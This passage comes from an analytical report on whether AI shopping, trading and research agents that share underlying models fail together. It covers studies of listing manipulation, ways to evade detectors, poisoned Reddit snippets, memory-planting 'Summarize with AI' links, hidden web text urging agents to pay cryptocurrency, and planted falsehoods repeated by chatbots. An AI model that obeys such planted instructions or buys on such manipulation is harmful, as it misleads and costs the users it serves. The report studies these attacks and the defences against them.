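| Wildlife tours | Sonnet (6 edits) | too long for Haiku | 46.7% |

Most edits that worked on Haiku failed on Sonnet, even though the pages and the developer were the same. The pizza edits that worked on Sonnet always worked on Haiku too. Similarly, in Gray Swan's second competition, attacks on the most robust models transferred best. For wildlife tours, even the edits built for Sonnet worked on Sonnet less than half the time, so the 22% is less low compared with that figure than with Haiku's 92%. Besides the weights, the models differed in their sampling settings, and Sonnet could reason before answering.

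A live search might not return the edited page, or might return it alongside different competitors. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) covers more models. It reports over 6,000 tests of manipulated search results on 13 models and found that their vulnerability varied.

### What shopping agents buy

Sellers can also try to influence agents with honest edits. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows. They had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose one, and shuffled the products' positions between runs.

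In one test, GPT-4.1 saw the sales figures for mouse pads and rewrote one product's title, with instructions not to invent features. The new title moved the size and material forward and shortened the rest. All three buyer models saw the same shop, but the new title raised the product's share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 points with Gemini. The Gemini gain was small enough to be due to chance.

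The researchers repeated this with one product in each of eight categories. Only six of the 24 combinations of category and model showed a clear gain, ranging from 9.0 to 23.6 points. No category showed a clear gain on all three models.

The models agreed more about signals that sellers do not write themselves. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then fitted a standard model of choice in which each product has a score U and the agent picks product j with probability

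exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

The score falls by b for each unit increase in the logarithm of the price. If a badge adds a to the score, the seller can multiply his price by exp(a / b) and be chosen just as often. For the shop's "Overall Pick" badge on Claude, a is 1.060 and b is 1.623, so the price can rise by 92%. The same calculation gives:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
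| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A seller who bought fake reviews would probably gain with all three models, because they all respond to the same numbers on the page. Position would be harder to exploit, because GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right half of the page.

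Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first made the badge much less valuable.

Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study, so the researchers could compare sales under the two versions in an unchanged shop. One smartwatch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points, and the best-selling lamp and toilet paper changed. The preview version had chosen products from the bottom row slightly more often, while the new one chose more often from the top. If several shops' agents depend on one hosted model, an update could shift all their purchases at once and could also make an edit that a seller had tuned to the old version ineffective.

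Agents sometimes chose badly even when no one was trying to influence them. When one of several identical products was 10% cheaper, GPT-4o still bought a more expensive one 6.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 1.2% of the time.

Newer models still make bad purchases. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping runs with nine models. All of them except Claude Opus bought the obviously fake deal at least once.

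### Detecting manipulated listings

A shop can try to catch manipulated listings before its model ranks them. Yu and colleagues' SCI-Defense has a language model score every listing for persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead to a verdict. In practice, a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 for any one device is enough to move a listing to the bottom. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance.

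A test of SCI-Defense used 1,152 listings and web pages to which a program had added fake reviews or step-by-step arguments. These additions put the targeted listing or page in the top three 57% of the time, compared with 16.5% without them. SCI-Defense caught 90% of the arguments and 96% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts.

The researchers also compared it with two defences that alter every listing. On a smaller set, they counted how many successful attacks each one blocked and how many honest products it pushed out of the top three:

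| Defence | Attacks blocked | Honest products pushed out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase every listing | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cut every listing to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| SCI-Defense | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

Even a 1.2% error rate would affect many honest sellers. If errors are independent, a search that returns ten honest listings has an 11% chance of demoting at least one. In a shop with a million listings, of which 1% are manipulated in these ways, the detector would flag about 9,300 manipulated listings and 11,900 honest ones. The detector does not check whether claims are true, so it might flag a wholesaler who truthfully boasts about ten thousand customers.

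The detection rates may also overstate the detector's accuracy. GPT-4o mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the listings, and its own style may be easier for it to detect. A stronger judge from the same family did equally well, but Yu and colleagues tested no other family. TopCited.ai, one of the organisations behind the paper, already uses the detector commercially. The experiments used only one ranking model, so they don't show whether the manipulated listings would have worked on a competitor's assistant.

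Attackers can evade the SCI-Defense detector. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of an honest listing, far fewer succeeded, but the detector stopped hardly any of those. It also missed text that makes no argument, such as a list of every kind of person who might use a product and every place they might use it. It caught 1 of 120 such listings, although the text improved the product's rank in 17.5% of searches. Competing shops that installed the same detector would all miss most listings of this kind, even if their agents ran on different models.

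## Simulated markets of similar agents

An agent that overpays for headphones hurts only its own shop, but if fifty agents order the same headphones on the same morning, the wholesaler runs out or raises his price, and each agent's choice affects the others. Researchers study this by letting many model-driven agents trade in a simulated market. In some of these experiments an attacker plants false text, while others involve no attack and show only that the agents behave alike. This similarity could let a single exploit do damage in many places at once, though it is not itself an exploit.

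### Whether models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with no attacker involved. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will usually agree on the right answers anyway. On a Stanford test with 71 models and four options per question, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face test with 349 open models and usually ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

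These gaps probably exaggerate how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two unrelated people might choose the same one. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job adverts, and measured how strongly their rating errors were correlated. The table shows how much each feature raised agreement on the two tests (in percentage points) and the error correlation on the CVs (in hundredths).

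| | Hugging Face test | Stanford test | CV ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 (could be chance) |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | not measured | not measured |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 | 8.6 |

Sharing a company or an architecture (the basic design of the network) makes models more alike, but accurate models resemble one another even when they share neither. A buyer can't always tell from the makers' names how alike two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

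They then used the CV ratings in a simulated job market where every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Still, using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, even though the models often made the same mistakes.

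When each firm could hire only one person, firms hired worst if they all shared one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. They hired best when they used the newest models from different companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the effect of their similarity.

### Agents told to differ

Firms sometimes want their agents to choose differently from their rivals' agents, for instance so that they don't all order from a wholesaler with little stock. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. It asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would get a reward for matching an unseen partner, or for differing from one. The table shows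 how often two partners gave the same answer.

| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The people could earn real money, while the models were only told of a reward. Agreement between copies of one model fell from 58% to 27% when the prompt offered a reward, but the copies still gave the same answer almost seven times as often as people when they were supposed to differ. Part of the fall may come from the wording, because only the prompts that offered a reward told the models to think thoroughly. Adding that instruction to the prompt without a reward reduced agreement to 45%.

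Models varied widely around this average. When told to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. The models' written reasoning often contained a sensible plan, such as choosing something obscure, but that doesn't help much if the other copy picks the same obscure city. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

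Simply telling an agent to be different is a poor substitute for having it choose at random from a list of valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, and different models 3%. A firm could probably lower these rates further by having ordinary software make the random choice.

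### Whether better trading models are more alike

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* examines similarity in trading decisions, again without an attacker. The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios, each with a share price, an estimate of the share's true value, its recent trend and volatility, and analysts' views. If the price is $100 and the estimated value is $120, a model should buy, which pushes the price towards the value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to such gaps, subtracted that response, and measured whether the remaining behaviour, such as reactions to the trend, was correlated across models.

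More capable pairs of models had higher correlations, whether the researchers measured capability by a knowledge test (p < 0.001) or by users' votes (p = 0.001). Sharing a provider had no significant effect with either measure (p = 0.28 and p = 0.39).

The researchers also calculated how much risk would remain if many models traded together. The remaining behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021. Of this, about 0.010 was common to the models, so it stays when their actions are averaged, just as correlated failures kept the spread of damage large in the earlier example with 100 firms. Only the other 0.011 shrinks as models are added:

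| Number of models | Variance of their average | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Even an unlimited number of such models would be only about as steady as two independent ones. The researchers checked this floor on the variance by repeatedly drawing groups of up to eight models, allowing the same model to appear more than once. With only seven models to draw from, the variance could not have fallen below 0.003 even if the models had been independent. The estimated floor is well above that, so the small pool can't explain all of it.

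The link with capability is less certain. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect more than a quarter of the data. The researchers don't mention correcting their p-values for this overlap. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlations even if they shared just as many tendencies. The remaining behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake either, since two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's report would count as correlated.

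The provider result is weaker still. The paper's text mentions seven models, but its table lists eight, two from each of four providers. Whichever one is left out, only three of the 21 pairs share a provider. In Kim and colleagues' CV data, which had 190 pairs, the estimated effect of sharing a provider had a standard error of 0.012. With 21 similarly scattered pairs, the standard error would be about 0.036, and the study would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.07. All the provider effects that Kim and colleagues found were smaller than that.

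The two studies are therefore compatible. Both found that better models are more alike, and Kim and colleagues had enough data to detect a small additional effect of coming from the same company. The trading researchers go too far when they suggest that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. No two firms in their panel used the same model, and in the coordination games, copies of one model agreed much more often than different models did.

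### Markets in which nobody attacks

Agents that think alike can improve a market if what they agree on is true. In other simulations by the trading panel's researchers, the true value of a single share rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each market mixed traders running the same language model with traders who placed random orders. The price stayed closer to the true value when a larger proportion of the traders were models. When all the traders were models, the average error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three, but it had the largest error because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

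The model traders had an estimate of the share's true value, which real traders lack. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which agents chose carriers without knowing what the others would do. Fifty firms each needed to send one load a day for thirty days, and twenty carriers had limited room. Each firm's agent read the carriers' prices, ratings, sizes and specialities, then ranked its top three. If its first choice was full, the load went to the second, then the third.

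On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on average. For each set of carriers, the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite. In one set, the favourite was the cheapest of the reliable, established carriers, so the agents may have agreed largely because it was a good offer.

The agreement didn't last, because full carriers had to turn loads away. Carriers with too many requests also raised their prices. For example, a carrier asked to take three times its capacity would charge 20% more the next day. By the end of the month, the three most popular carriers received 42% of first choices, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices change more slowly, demand took longer to spread out but ended up about as dispersed, which suggests that limited capacity was the main reason it spread. The correction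 raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the firms' surplus.

Changing what the agents saw reduced crowding more than mixing their models did. Using all three developers' models reduced the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left reduced that share to 29% and doubled the firms' surplus. Shorter lists also reduced crowding among GPT agents. The top three carriers' share was 26 to 31% when GPT agents saw at most ten carriers, but 43% when they saw all twenty. With Claude agents, it stayed between 25% and 31% regardless of the list's length.

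All fifty agents used the same prompt template, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first day's agreement as an upper limit for separately designed agents. The self-correction also depends on scarcity. It might protect shops from a doctored headphone listing if the wholesaler ran out of headphones, but it wouldn't stop a planted instruction from making agents leak bank details, because one leak doesn't prevent another.

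Prices can also make agents crowd together. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash about the size of the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares. When they added 400 agents running a model that sells when prices fall, the drop grew from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved. Each sale could lower the price further and give the other agents another reason to sell. In the freight market, by contrast, agents moved away from a popular carrier because it became more expensive.

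### Markets fed false information

In the single-share market, the researchers gave the model traders eight comments each round. When the comments were varied and mixed, all three models still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. The researchers then made every comment say that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high, and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With only model traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

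An agent that believed the comments might value a $120 share at about $90 and sell it for $100. When the comments were mixed, every order pushed the price in the right direction. When they were misleading, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did, along with 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This is evidence that false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but not that a shared model caused the damage. Every agent received the same false text, and a single trader with enough money could move the price the wrong way if it believed that text. Each market also contained only one language model, so the experiment couldn't test whether a mix of models would have done better. The researchers attribute the result mainly to the shared information, which would affect agents from any model family. They ran each condition only three times.

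Researchers could test what a shared model adds to the damage by giving the same false comments to markets whose agents all use one model and to markets whose agents use several. They could also give each agent different false comments. If the damage then disappeared, the shared comments would be the main cause.

Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash separately, and each sold its entire holding after one fake headline. The models did the same after reading a fake press release from 2000 that had wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 16 minutes. In simulated markets with 400 agents that made the same decisions as the models, the headline caused a crash every time. Dividing the agents among the three developers' models would probably have given little protection.

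The original Emulex hoax worked long before language models, so falling for it is not unique to them. The simulated agents were dangerous because each sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large shares didn't start in any of the 300 runs with the headline. An automatic halt that didn't wait for the model, or a fixed limit on losses, prevented the crashes. Both can work even if every agent believes the headline, because they don't rely on the model's judgement. Yet none of the 15 academic designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a halt.

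### An attack that spreads through prices

An attack can also hurt a competitor whose agent never sees it. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which two or three firms sold similar products at prices set by language models. In one attack, they added a sentence to one firm's market data and left the other firms' data unchanged. The sentence said that the market was stagnating and demand was weakening, but demand in the simulation never weakened.

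Lee and Park measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is what the firms would earn by acting together as a monopoly. With two firms using Gemma 2 9B, the sentence lowered the average from −0.15 to −3.84. In their market, this means each firm went from a profit of about 21 cents per potential customer to a loss of about 22 cents. The effects reached the other firm because it could see and respond to its rival's prices.

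The same sentence affected other models very differently. It lowered the score by 2.76 points with Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.88 with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the score changed by only 0.35, which could be due to chance.

Only one agent had read the false sentence, but both firms were affected, so someone counting affected firms could wrongly conclude that the attack had transferred between agents. Using a different model for the second firm might not have protected it, if that model also responded to a competitor's lower price. Transfer experiments avoid this confusion by sending the attack to each agent separately.

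### Dishonest sellers and fast ones

*Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation, puts agents on both sides of a trade. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask questions and pay, while the businesses' agents answer and make offers. In some tests, the attacker is a dishonest business that doctors its description. It can receive up to three payments per test. With GPT-4.1 agents, it usually averaged fewer than one, but with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B agents, hidden instructions often brought it all three.

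The researchers also found that, without any manipulation, agents running on every model they tested accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the most evenly in one test, but it still accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of search results had much less effect on the leading models, which chose each of three identical businesses about equally often wherever it appeared in the list.

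If the offers were also identical, taking the first one would be a reasonable way to save time, and the result would not show that agents ignore better offers that arrive later. The researchers fear that agents do ignore them. If they do, a seller could exploit every model in the study by replying faster than his competitors, without deceiving anyone.

Giving agents more options often made their choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 and 4.3% with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accept. Showing fewer options could help here, as it did for the GPT agents in the freight market, but it would also give the platform more control over which businesses get customers.

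### Evidence from live trading

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, also describes experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language-model agents herded, or copied others, less than people did. The agents relied mostly on their own information. These results are still consistent with the simulations, because agents that ignore one another can all sell at once if they use the same model or read the same headline.

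Economists can measure herding in real markets, for instance by checking whether many investors buy or sell the same share at once. No study in the survey applied such measures to live trading by AI agents or recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

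## Cases observed in deployed assistants and agents

Outside the laboratory, a single web page has misled products from several companies, and a single software flaw has exposed coding agents from four companies. In the best-documented public cases, the products ran either on different models or on models that outsiders couldn't identify, so none of these cases clearly shows an exploit spreading among rivals because they share a base model. There is also little evidence of harm to users, though some shoppers have lost money to fake shops of the kind ChatGPT has recommended.

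### One false story, several chatbots

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain fooled several chatbots with one blog post. On his own website, he ranked technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, put himself first and made up a championship in South Dakota. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

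One page therefore affected products from two competing companies. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's models and the other two on Google's, so a shared base model can't be the reason. The claim harmed nobody, since Germain had deliberately picked a silly subject.

That subject also made the test easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, so Germain's page had almost no competition. When a Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, the chatbot she was targeting still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his claim carried more weight in searches by then because several blogs and the BBC had repeated it, although the BBC said it was false.

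A few months earlier, a marketer at Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, had tested eight assistants on a more elaborate lie. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes how he invented a luxury paperweight maker and built it a website. He then published three false accounts of the company, one each on a blog, Reddit and the publishing site Medium, and an official FAQ that contradicted them. The Medium article corrected some of the blog's falsehoods before adding new ones.

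He asked each assistant 56 questions, many of which assumed something untrue. Gemini and Perplexity repeated the planted falsehoods in 37 to 39% of their answers. Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode also adopted parts of the false story. Two versions of ChatGPT repeated the falsehoods in under 7% of answers and cited the official page in 84%.

Claude kept answering that the company didn't exist, but it also never used the company's website, so it may have avoided the lies only because it hadn't read them. The same could be true of the hot dog article, since an assistant that doesn't find a page looks as resistant as one that reads and rejects it.

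The comparison between Copilot and ChatGPT matters most here because Microsoft has long built Copilot on OpenAI's models. If the two used the same model in this test, sharing it didn't lead both to accept the false story, and the difference came from how each product searched or from its scaffold's instructions about what to trust. But Makosiewicz doesn't report which model Copilot used. He also asked most of his questions through programming interfaces, which may search differently from the apps that shoppers use.

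### Instructions that stay in memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the website's owner as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant saves that instruction, it can influence answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

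Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links people had received by email. All were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Free software that generates the buttons made the method easy to copy.

The buttons can open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, so a company can use the same wording on several rival products. However, Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behaviour in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses everything on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells software that can search for these links, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

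This method uses two features that the rival products share, links that fill in a request and memory that lasts between conversations. It doesn't require a weakness in a shared model. The request reaches the model as if the user had typed it, so any assistant that does what its user asks might save it. Whichever model a firm uses, it could block the method by asking the user before saving anything that came from a link.

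### Comments on pages that many agents read

A seller can also post a comment on a page that assistants already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report. All three used GPT-4o mini and the same search service, so this is a rare test of different agents that share one model.

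The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the snippet from one page, such as a Reddit thread. They posted nothing online. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-written page that had come up most often in earlier searches. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription.

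| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, among runs that returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The agents' rates differed even though they used the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's lower rates to a step that passes on only the passages most relevant to each part of the report. The gap was wider when the researchers altered pages across a whole online community. In that test, when the search had returned an altered page, STORM named the product 56.9% of the time and OmniThink 23.1%. Rates also varied by subject. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of the reports whose searches had found it, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

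The researchers chose the page separately for each agent, so these rates don't measure how well a single comment transfers. They also measured how often the agents relied on the same pages. Co-STORM had 54 user-written pages that came up for at least two questions on a topic. Of these, 37 (69%) also recurred for STORM, but only 16 (30%) for OmniThink. STORM had 163 recurring pages, and only 23% of them recurred for Co-STORM. So an attacker who picks a page by watching an agent that reads little is more likely to also reach one that reads a lot than the other way round.

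Zhang and colleagues counted commercial agents' citations rather than attacking the agents, because an attack would have required putting false information on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's equivalent. A comment might therefore reach Google's agent much more often than OpenAI's, although an agent can read pages that it doesn't cite. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* links the results to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which goes beyond what the experiments showed.

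Marketers are already trying the method. After a draft of the research became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements realised that spammers were targeting the community and changed its rules. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and agencies flooding Reddit with promotional and fake posts to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search. That entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is stronger evidence that these campaigns exist than that they work.

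Zhang and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. Co-STORM's searches returned the planted text for 99 of them, and 46 of its reports named a nonexistent compound. No one has published a similar figure for how often real spam changes ChatGPT's or Google's answers, or reported whether anyone took a supplement because of it.

### Fake shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and which regional websites they had. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, relays the results from The Verge. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of those answers,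 listed it without comment in 34% and warned the shopper against it in 9%.

Podqi defined risk broadly, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, and included abandoned web addresses as well as shops that posed as a brand or sold suspected counterfeits. Some assistants also invented regional shops for the brands. Those answers were ordinary mistakes, and nobody had exploited the assistant, but they could become dangerous if a fraudster later took over the address.

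The percentages alone don't show whether the same fake shop misled several assistants, but Podqi's data could. Antipov gives a total of 6,795 answers. If each assistant gave a third of them, Podqi asked 2,265 questions, and independent errors would put a risky site in all three answers to only about one question:

2,265 × 0.15 × 0.08 × 0.04 ≈ 1.1

If the real number were 30, the assistants would clearly be failing together, but a shared model would be only one possible reason. Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands, and when a small brand has few genuine pages, a fake shop may rank near the top of every search.

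ChatGPT and Gemini did not share a model, but it is unclear whether Perplexity shared one with either of them. Perplexity has let customers choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither Landymore nor Antipov says which model produced its answers.

The share of answers that included a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within the same month. The companies may have improved their products, or some of the fake shops may have disappeared. Podqi wrote the questions itself and has no data on how many people clicked a link or lost money.

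The security company Netcraft found fewer problems when it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. In its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, about 49 of 2,905 responses (1.7%) contained malicious links. The lower rate fits Podqi's finding that large brands are safer, but the two companies asked different questions. Both sell protection against fake sites.

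The best evidence of harm concerns ChatGPT alone. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley collapsed in January 2026 and became part of Next, another retailer. Customers kept searching for its old website, and fraudsters built copies of it. Futurism reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending such copies to people who asked for the brand's bags. Android Authority reports that people who ordered from cloned shops lost money and exposed their payment details, but this does not establish how many of them found the shops through ChatGPT.

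In these cases, a person could still inspect the shop before paying, but agents that buy on their own remove that check. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) raised this concern in late November. In the Christmas shopping test that Manic describes, the models bought the fake deal in 37% of runs.

### Agents that pay or run code

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. This shows that some attackers are targeting agents that can spend money, but not that any agent has paid.

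*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Programmers can extend these agents with plugins, and can "pin" a plugin so that the agent should load only one exact version of it. The flaw let the owner of the plugin's online repository substitute malicious code anyway, without the programmer clicking anything. This is the clearest recent example of one flaw in several firms' agents, but it is unrelated to their models.

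The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports a warning from researchers, which is not evidence that criminals used the flaw. Three of the four agents come from companies that build their own models, and the flaw is in the software that loads plugins, so changing the model would not have helped. Shared models are more likely to have contributed to the IDEsaster flaws in code editors, which depended on a model following planted text.

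### Why a shared model is hard to prove

When two assistants repeat the same falsehood, that may be very weak evidence that they share a model. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they do, which is in line with the earlier estimate for prominent agents, and that both have read the same page. The text on the page sways a given model with probability w. If the assistants share a model and always respond alike, the text sways both with probability w. If they respond independently, the probability is w². The chance that they share a model, given that both were swayed, is then

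0.25w / (0.25w + 0.75w²) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75w)

When two products accept the same claim, they are more likely to share a foundation model, but the evidence is weak if most models would accept that claim. Suppose the chance of a shared model is 25% beforehand, products that share a model always respond alike, and other products respond independently. If both products accept a claim that sways 80% of models, the chance rises only to 29%. If the claim sways 10% of models, the chance rises to 77%. The public cases mostly involve claims that models are easily led to accept, on subjects with few competing pages, and these cases reveal the least about shared weaknesses. A difficult exploit that worked on two products and failed on most others would be far more informative.

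The calculation assumes that both assistants read the page, but outsiders usually can't check this. Żatuchin (2026) notes in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* that the citations an assistant displays don't reveal everything it retrieved. In the main part of his audit, though, about 18% of the cited sites received 80% of the citations, so rivals can easily pick up the same false claim from the same popular site.

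Published cases also exaggerate how well exploits transfer, because people rarely report failed attempts. If 100 marketers each plant a false claim, and each claim independently has a 20% chance of working on each of two assistants, about four claims will work on both. If journalists write only about those four, transfer will look perfect, even though success on one assistant doesn't make success on the other more likely. The failed attempt to take Germain's title is a rare exception, and we know about it because his own attempt had become famous.

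Some successful attacks also go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues compared each agent's manipulated reports with its clean reports on the same questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was at least 0.86 for each agent. Clean reports on different questions about one topic were less alike, at 0.72 to 0.80. The invented product was usually a small addition to an otherwise normal report, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

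Answers also vary without any attack. In a test by the marketing agency Fractl, about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). If a screenshot shows two assistants recommending the same dubious shop, the match could therefore be a coincidence. An investigator would need to repeat the question many times before either company changed its product.

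A convincing case would need two firms' products known to run the same model or derivatives of it. The same text would have to mislead both, while products on other models read it and were not misled. Ideally, one firm would later switch models and the exploit would stop working on its product. Cursor's and Cognition's coding agents would be good candidates, since both companies have named their Kimi base models. The firms' own incident logs could already contain such a case, because they record which model version was running and what text it received.

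## Official assessments, disclosure and repair of shared flaws

Financial supervisors worry about shared models because a mistake that many banks make at once can harm people who never dealt with any of those banks. The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* considers what would happen if "common weaknesses in widely used models cause many firms to misestimate certain risks". Banks could then misprice loans and lend to the wrong borrowers. This could happen without an attacker, but a borrower who found the weakness could also exploit it by applying to one bank after another.

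This is a judgement about what could happen. A year later, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), told a parliamentary committee that the evidence so far showed financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, such as agents, "in a manner that would present systemic risk". She expected the risk to grow, possibly fast, because firms plan to expand their use of advanced AI.

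### What supervisors have measured

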